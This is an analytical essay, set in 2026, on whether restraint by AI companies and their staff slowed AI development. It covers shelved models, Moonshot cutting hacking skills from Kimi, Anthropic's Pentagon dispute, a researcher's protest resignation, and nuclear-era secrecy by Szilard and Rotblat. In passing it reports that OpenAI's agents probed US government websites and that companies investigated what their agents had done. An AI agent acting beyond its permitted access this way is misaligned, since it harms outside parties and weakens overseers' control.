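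OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Since the earlier model could have come out on any day in October, OpenAI's customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved flagship. In the meantime, they had the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released between the two flagships (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

OpenAI seems to have stayed near the front despite the delay. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives the company's own comparison on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points while costing less than a third as much to run. It also beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, but the Claude result left out nine tasks. Artificial Analysis still ranked the Claude model first.

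Anthropic led the public rankings in late October, when GPT-6.1 Astra would have been on sale. Whether it led because OpenAI shelved Astra depends on how that model would have scored. The effect on research is even less clear. OpenAI had already trained Astra and could apply what it had learned to the next model, which it expected to be more capable. Dropping Astra may have freed people to finish its successor sooner. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and they clearly slowed them in this case.

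### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot kept to its schedule but removed material about cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make the model less useful to criminals. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The model's failure rate on the test therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But it still scored 48 points higher than the previous model, which is about 83% of the 57.5 points Moonshot would otherwise have gained. The new Kimi would still be far more useful to a criminal than the old one. General training probably teaches a model most of what it needs for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program is much like understanding the program.

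Because the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the model further on the missing material, which limits how long the removal can protect anyone. The removal may still stop people who can download a model but don't know how to retrain it.

Moonshot appears to have lost little commercially. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. Rivals should find this kind of restraint easier to copy than a pause, since it doesn't delay them. It is hard to tell so soon whether any will. Alibaba's flagship Qwen4-Max, which came out in mid-November, doesn't help answer that, because Alibaba didn't release its weights at all and so faced a different problem.

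### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

A company can also hold back by refusing a customer, as Google did when it withdrew from the Pentagon's Project Maven. Anthropic was willing to work for the military and already supplied Claude for classified use, but it wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic wouldn't give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies at the end of February 2026 to stop using its products. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems.

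Rival developers quickly took on the work. xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems for any lawful purpose, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI's contract also allowed all lawful purposes, but the company said the terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It would also run the models on its own cloud systems, keep control of their safety filters and involve staff with security clearance. After critics said the wording was too loose, OpenAI amended the agreement within days to bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans more explicitly. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

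When Anthropic refused, its rival OpenAI replaced it almost immediately, so Anthropic's stand can't have kept frontier AI out of the military for long. But it may have changed the terms. OpenAI had to defend its contract in public against the limits Anthropic had asked for, and then tightened one of the limits. People disagree about how much the limits restrain the Pentagon, because they rely partly on existing law, which the government's own lawyers interpret.

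The Pentagon had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in court, with mixed results by December 2026. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

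The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This could matter more to rivals than the lost contract. Any developer that wants to prevent some uses of its models needs some influence over them, and now has reason to fear that the government will treat that influence as a threat. OpenAI's agreement suggests that a company can still negotiate limits, but a company considering an outright refusal knows it could lose much more than one customer.

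### Delayed release and delayed research

Most of these companies delayed a release but continued their research. A delay can still slow progress at the frontier indirectly, because the company earns less and its competitors have less to copy. An unreleased model also attracts less attention, and attention brings investors to the whole field. LaMDA is the most important possible example of this effect, but estimating any slowdown requires guessing how the public would have received a chatbot in 2021.

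OpenAI's pauses in August and September, Anthropic's smaller pauses and its six-week postponement of pretraining all delayed research directly, but only briefly. Even if all other work had stopped, the September pause could have delayed the technology by at most 11 days plus the time needed to repeat the abandoned run. If OpenAI led by less than that, or not at all, the direct effect on the frontier was smaller.

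A case has to meet stricter conditions to show that restraint changed what rivals did. The rivals must have known about the restraint, it must have lasted long enough for them to respond, and they must have had no other reason to act as they did. Anthropic explained its decision about the first Claude publicly only afterwards. OpenAI's September pause was too short for rivals to respond, and during Anthropic's slowdown in the same months, rivals had other reasons to act as they did. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was public, and rivals have had more than two months to react, but their releases in that time mostly reflect plans they had already made.

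GPT-2 is a better test, because OpenAI withheld it for months and everyone in the field knew what was being withheld. Leahy said that OpenAI's reasons had changed his mind about publishing a copy, but Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs anyway, and one willing group was enough to make the model available. The Pentagon dispute also allows a fairly confident answer, since OpenAI reached its agreement just as Anthropic lost its place. But both cases concern who would supply something that already existed, so they are weak evidence about whether a rival would speed up or slow down its research if a leading company stopped training for six months.

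Release dates aren't enough to tell within a few weeks how a rival responded to a pause. It would be much more useful to know how the rival divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before and after the pause, and when it started its next large training run. Companies keep this information private, although outside evaluators with enough access could collect it.

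## What AI workers achieved by resigning, petitioning or staying

An ordinary researcher who leaves a large AI company barely slows it down, so objectors can achieve much only by changing what other people do. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best test so far, because no earlier objection by an AI worker had spread as widely.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8 Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic that day. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were stuck in a race because they believed no rival would behave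 as responsibly as they would.

In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would make it cut corners. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money by resigning, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). The number of readers was probably smaller, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. The audience was still huge for such a warning. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jan Leike's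 resignation from OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million.

Several of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

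Politicians reacted within two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

Amodei then called for a slower pace on September 12, with support from his main rivals and the head of Microsoft. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compares the two men's statements and finds that they agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be needed, but Amodei ruled this out in his essay.

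President Trump rejected a slowdown. On September 14 he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that the fears were a hoax. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who suspected that Amodei wanted rules in order to hobble newer rivals. Sacks told the companies that they could slow down if their models scared them, but should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Although Sacks opposed regulation, his advice to companies was much the same as SURA's. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

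Congress had plenty of AI proposals but no timetable for passing them. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three in the Senate: Kennedy's bill, Sanders's ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators expected none of the three to advance. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor.

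The proposals were stronger by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4.

### What the resignation caused

Nobody has identified a training run or a release that changed because Coxon resigned. Anthropic had already paused some training by the start of September. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI paused partly in response to growing concern, which employees had expressed in their July statement, and both companies were also investigating what their agents had done. On August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It paused in September after a security breach, and it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results.

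The most likely exception is Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining by six weeks. By then Amodei had spent two months arguing publicly for a slower pace, and Anthropic may have felt obliged to do something visible because its own staff had just endorsed a warning about extinction. But Amodei could easily have reached the same decision if Coxon had stayed, since he had signed the July statement and Anthropic had called in June for a way to slow AI down.

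The federal government was also acting on AI before September. In June it used export control laws to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. This was more forceful than anything Congress did in the weeks after the resignation. On July 23 members of both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, which provides for independent audits and reports of serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One of the three December bills is a revision of it.

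The clearest written evidence of the resignation's influence is a letter to Senate leaders dated September 16. In it, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for binding safety standards, citing the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". They also asked Congress not to override stronger state laws. A draft House bill in June would have frozen state laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The campaigners therefore got what they wanted on this point, at least on paper. It is impossible to say how much the resignation contributed, because the letter also cited the incidents, and an election and several more incidents came before December.

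The White House also changed course. By December, a body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, which gave the government a more direct reason to act than a researcher's fears.

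Coxon's warning spread when earlier ones had not. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributes this to timing. He suggests that the public was not receptive when earlier workers resigned, but that the Hugging Face attack and AI's successes in mathematics had changed this by September, and Coxon's warning happened to come next. Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against data centres in February and March, which gave people another reason to distrust the industry.

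Sharma left the same company with a similar warning seven months earlier than Coxon, before the summer's attacks. Coxon's warning spread further, which fits Lambert's explanation. But senior colleagues also confirmed Coxon's account under their own names, which paddo considers the main reason it spread, and Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview in advance. These two cases alone can't show how much each factor mattered.

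Lichtenberg also mentions *availability cascades*, in which people come to believe something partly because they keep hearing it. A cascade can start almost by accident and spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The attention Coxon got is therefore poor evidence that his warning was sounder than Sharma's, and another researcher who did exactly what he did might get hardly any.

If a debate about AI was already likely, something other than Coxon's resignation would probably have started it soon. OpenAI announced its September pause on the 25th, 17 days after Coxon's posts. If that news would have set off the same debate, the resignation brought it forward by two and a half weeks. If Amodei would have published his essay on September 12 anyway, the resignation may have brought it forward by only four days. These are guesses, but they give some reason to doubt that one man changed the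 politics of AI.

Coxon may have had a more lasting effect on what people were afraid of. A hacking incident makes people worry about hacking, but when an insider says that the people building AI fear extinction, and colleagues confirm it, senators can discuss extinction too. Lambert thinks this was harmful, because he considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and expects some people to dismiss every AI risk along with it. Emily Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do (Forlini (2026)). That is a little unfair, since he had suggested a temporary ban, but he did leave the details to others, and Amodei had a detailed plan ready within four days.

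### Earlier protests and departures

In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, as Scott Shane and Daisuke Wakabayashi reported in *'The Business of War'* (2018). About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. It also promised not to build AI for weapons.

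The protest clearly kept Google out of Project Maven, but it didn't stop the project. The Pentagon got its software from other contractors whose staff were less likely to object, including the defence companies Anduril and Palantir, and in 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. The protesters also won a promise from Google about weapons, which lasted more than six years until the company dropped it in February 2025.

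In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company that July. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but that none of them could stop alone.

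Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google that May to speak freely. He was 75 and could not have slowed Google by withdrawing his labour. At the end of the month, he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement about extinction. In November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The letter and Hinton's warnings probably helped put AI safety on governments' agendas, although ChatGPT had already given them a reason to pay attention. Google released its first Gemini model in December.

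OpenAI lost several safety researchers in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May. They had led the company's Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. Sutskever founded a new company to build superintelligence safely.

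One resignation did lead to a change at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo left that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI released former employees from them within days. Kokotajlo's complaint was specific, outsiders could check it, and OpenAI could fix the problem without delaying a model, whereas Coxon asked for a much bigger change.

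Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts reached the White House. Coxon hopes to do similar work and names the group as an inspiration, according to his interview with TIME, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. A resignation can therefore have benefits years later, through the work the person does next and the people who follow their example.

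Departures can also speed up the race to develop AI. A group of people worried about safety left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic may or may not have made the world safer, but it became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

### Hunger strikes and the effect of radicals

In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter held a hunger strike for several weeks outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop its race to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held another outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same.

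None of the companies stopped. Four months later, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. This was close to what Trazzi had demanded, but nobody has shown that the strike influenced his remark.

A protest that fails to win its own demand can still help people who ask for less by making them look reasonable. It can also hurt them by discrediting the whole cause. Sociologists call both outcomes the *radical flank effect*.

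Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two experiments with 2,772 people for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate group campaigning on animal rights or climate change, and about a second group in the same movement. The moderate group was always described the same way, but people supported it more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

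The effect looks small outside the laboratory. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, and a United Nations climate summit that month might account for some of the rise.

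Radical groups can lose a lot of public support themselves. In six experiments reported in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported movements less when the movements used more extreme tactics. In *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'* (2019), Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza studied a riot that broke out in Barcelona while a survey was in progress, and found that support for the Spanish protest movement 15-M fell by 12 percentage points on average. A violent AI protest would therefore be unwise, since uninvolved campaigners might gain two or three points of support while the group responsible lost many more.

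These results don't apply easily to resignations. SURA combines a radical demand with very mild tactics, since people only have to quit and explain why. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, that combination neither increased nor reduced support for moderates, so they offer little evidence for Lambert's fear that talk of extinction will discredit moderate campaigners. A hunger strike is harder to classify, because strikers harm only themselves. All of these studies measured public opinion, while a critic inside an AI company is often trying to influence a few executives.

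### What people changed by staying

The Maven protest came mostly from employees who stayed at Google. Roughly 250 signed the letter and kept their jobs for every one who resigned. Google had to consider what it would be like to employ thousands of unhappy engineers, and how many more might leave.

OpenAI's staff used the same kind of threat more openly in November 2023. The board had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. No other action by AI workers has reversed such a large decision so quickly. The threat depended on nearly everyone signing and on a rival that would hire them all at once. The employees also stood to make a lot of money from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Critics who want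 a company to slow down have none of these advantages, since slowing down would probably reduce the value of their colleagues' shares.

The results at Microsoft were more mixed. In 2025 some employees protested against the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud and AI services, and Microsoft fired several of them. That September it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Microsoft credited a Guardian investigation, which had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's servers for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The protests may have made the evidence harder to ignore, but the company acted only after the Guardian published it. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

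The clearest failure involved OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over the next four years. Jeremy Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team never received it. People familiar with the matter told him that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though it never asked for close to 20%.

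The promise was also weaker than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 would be only 2.5% of what it had three years later. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. The team had everything an inside critic could reasonably hope for, including a co-founder in charge and a public commitment to a specific share of computing power. But outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping that commitment, and nobody at the company could enforce it.

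Ordinary safety staff had trouble too. OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that in the spring of 2024 the company squeezed safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet its launch date, and that it sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

Two years later, people who had stayed at OpenAI ran the tests that led it to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. By then the company had rules that a model could fail, so they didn't have to defeat their managers. Most inside influence probably works this way. An employee who helps write such a rule, or runs the tests honestly, can affect a release without winning an argument in the week of the launch. This influence is hard to see from outside, so public cases understate it. Failed attempts are easier to find, because disappointed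 people leave and talk to reporters.

Employees who stay don't necessarily use their influence. Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues before he left and found that most shared his worries. He told TIME that they had accepted the race as inevitable and were concentrating on doing their own work as safely as possible. If he is right, many people at Anthropic were worried but put much less pressure on the company than their number would suggest.

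### Leaving and staying compared

Suppose a safety researcher at a leading company is deciding whether to resign in protest this year. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what she would need to estimate.

| | Leaving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an opening | 2% that her resignation spreads widely | 50% that the company faces a major safety decision and consults her team |
| Chance that she then changes the result | 5% | 1% |
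| Cut in the risk of catastrophe if she does | 1 percentage point | 0.2 percentage points |
| Expected cut in risk | 0.001 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |

The expected cut is the product of the three estimates above it, and it comes out equal for the two choices. Public pressure would achieve more if it succeeded, because a law or a joint pause would cover every company, while a decision inside one company does not bind its rivals. The 1% includes only cases in which she changes a decision that her replacement would have left alone.

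Her chance of reaching a wide audience might be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. It doesn't seem to depend much on rank, since Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and reached far more people than Leike, who had led a team. The chance that wide attention changes an important decision is much less certain, and might be anywhere from 0.5% to 20%.

For most people, the chance that a worker changes a decision from inside determines whether staying is worth more than leaving, and it varies more from person to person than the other estimates. For a junior researcher whom managers rarely consult, it might be 0.1%, which makes staying worth 0.0001 points, a tenth as much as leaving. For a head of safety who can block a release, it might be 10%, which makes staying worth 0.01 points, ten times as much as leaving.

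With the other numbers fixed, staying is better if her chance of changing an inside decision is more than a fifth of the chance that wide attention would change an outside one. If the outside chance is 5%, she needs an inside chance above 1%. Coxon got as much attention as anyone could hope for, but three months later no law had passed and no company had clearly changed its plans because of him. One case is weak evidence, but if it persuades her to lower the outside chance to 1%, she needs an inside chance above only 0.2%.

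She may well overestimate her influence, because her salary and friendships give her a reason to. Sutskever and Leike presumably thought theirs was considerable when OpenAI announced the 20% promise. She could judge hers better by looking for decisions in the past year that would have gone the other way with the person who would replace her. If she can't name one, 0.1% is probably a closer estimate than 10%.

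The result is different for someone like Coxon, who worked on capabilities. Managers seldom ask such people whether a model is safe enough, so they have little influence over that decision if they stay. Their work also brings more powerful models slightly closer. Leaving is therefore the better choice unless public attention is almost useless.

She could also stay and speak, as Hubinger did. Suppose a colleague resigns with a warning, and her public confirmation raises the chance that it spreads widely from 2% to 4%. That increase is worth 0.001 points, as much as her own resignation would have been, and she keeps whatever influence she has inside. This works only if someone else is willing to resign and her employer tolerates what she says.

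She could also stay for now and resign later, when more people might be listening. At the starting numbers this is better than leaving at once, because she gets the value of staying and may still get the value of leaving. The junior researcher gains only 0.0001 points by staying. If a later resignation would be worth the same as one now, waiting is better for her only if she is more than 90% certain to resign when the time comes, and few people can be that sure.

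## Nuclear scientists who hid results, refused or objected

Outsiders can't yet see how rival AI companies reacted internally when a researcher resigned or a competitor paused. Much of the equivalent evidence for nuclear weapons is now public. Historians can use wartime German reports, American committee papers and the memoirs of Soviet bomb designers to compare what objectors hoped to achieve with what the other side was doing.

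### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. A neutron would strike a nucleus and release more neutrons, which would strike more nuclei. He feared this could lead to a bomb. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart relates in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard's British colleagues found the idea of scientific secrecy alien and thought his reaction would not work. The mechanisms he was then considering would indeed not have worked.

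In January 1939 Szilard learned that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. If splitting it released neutrons, a chain reaction was possible after all. He wanted to keep any such finding from the Germans, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be cautious, Fermi by playing down the possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst.

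On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who was likely to try the same experiment. He said he might cable later if the physicists in New York agreed on secrecy, but weeks passed without a cable. Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie that week about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to think he would publish first if they waited. In March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just asked their journal to delay printing it.

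Szilard still hoped to hide the number of neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. On March 31 his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot-Curie's team to propose that physicists submit their papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

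Joliot-Curie refused. Weart gives several reasons:

- He believed in open science, and thought that nuclear power was a much nearer prospect than a bomb.
- He doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him.
- Being first would help his team to raise money for its research.
- He expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood why fission mattered.
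- An American news service had reported that the Washington group had made his discovery before him.

The news service was wrong. The Washington group had detected a few stray neutrons that appear seconds after fission and can't sustain a chain reaction, but the report helped convince the French that the secret was already out. A similar misunderstanding arose at Columbia, where George Pegram, the head of the physics department, had to decide whether to publish. Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew Columbia's results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard had told the man in confidence.

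On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain, George Thomson warned the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official nuclear research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

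One laboratory's refusal was therefore enough to defeat the pact, and its publication sped up the German project, the rival Szilard feared most. The pact would probably only have delayed the Germans, because they already knew about fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves. Weart notes that few laboratories had the equipment and the interest to do so in early 1939, so the delay might have been worth having, but nobody can say whether it would have lasted weeks or years.

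### What the graphite secret was worth

American physicists began to keep their results secret in 1940. In February Szilard finished a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the journal to hold it back. He also hoped the threat of publication would push the government into funding the research, so Albert Einstein told the White House, through an intermediary, that the paper would appear in print unless somebody stopped it.

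A reactor like this needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In April Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon, of which graphite is one form, absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But this time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied.

Other physicists soon followed. In June two scientists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, apparently without seeing its connection with bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, with no help from the government. Ernest Lawrence admitted that he would have opposed this six months earlier.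 Germany had just defeated France, which probably did more to change people's minds than Szilard's arguments.

In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and got a high figure. Germany gave up on graphite and tried to use heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never had enough of it to build a working reactor. Weart argues that publishing the American measurement could have changed the Germans' approach, and conceivably the course of the war. After the war, Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, blamed Bothe's experiment for the decision to abandon graphite.

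Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this story. They translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime results. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns, and a lower figure means a material absorbs fewer neutrons. Bothe's figure for pure carbon was 7.5, just under the 7.8 that a colleague had calculated as the limit for a working reactor. The modern figure is about 3.2. Bothe's was too high partly because he used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, as Fermi also did, and partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Fermi's 1940 figure of 3.0 was nearly right, but Park and colleagues think this was largely an accident.

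The Germans found the boron without American help. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported it within months of Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the nuclear programme in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's sample had been impure but judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany's best graphite had come from American petroleum coke, but imports of the coke had stopped in January 1940. The steel industry was also desperately short of coke. Park and colleagues conclude that the army made a reasonable choice given its shortages.

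The Americans had trouble with boron too, and for a time Szilard and Fermi considered other moderators. They succeeded after a graphite company found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and the government then gave their orders priority over the rest of the industry's. Germany lacked such coke and was unwilling to spend so much on a distant prospect.

The documents support Park and colleagues better than Weart, but part of Weart's argument still holds. If the American figure had been published in the summer of 1940, Bothe would have known at once that something in his graphite was absorbing neutrons. German physicists would have had more than a year to look for purer carbon before the army lost interest. They might still have failed, since the chemical method of removing boron dates from 1947. So the secrecy had a small chance of making a large difference, a good deal less than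 Szilard's admirers sometimes claim.

The secrecy could also have misled an ally. Weart points out that British physicists followed the exiled French team in favouring heavy water and thought carbon was an unlikely choice. In 1942 the secrecy itself alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed that American and British journals no longer carried work on fission. He inferred that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on the British research, so his letter was only part of the reason Moscow restarted its own.

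### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on the bomb in Britain in 1939. He disliked the idea of scientists making such a weapon, but he thought that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. Rotblat joined the American project at Los Alamos, New Mexico, early in 1944.

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat wrote 40 years later, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally, as thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. Towards the end of the year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. This removed his reason for being on the project, and he asked to leave.

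Security officers then produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that they had invented conversations, and the head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason for his departure was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

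Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons, according to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*. He thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work. Among those who did, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and they meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he added that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many people's minds.

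The scientists who waited for the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, had only three weeks to object before the United States bombed Hiroshima. This is a bad precedent for people who plan to stay in a dangerous project and object only at the decisive moment.

Much of this comes mainly from Rotblat's own recollections. Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers he left behind contradict parts of his account. The news that Germany would not get a bomb was also older than he knew. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned this in the summer of 1943 but made no intense effort to tell their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they did hear. Perhaps more people would have left if they had known a year earlier, although those who stayed mainly out of curiosity would presumably have stayed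 anyway.

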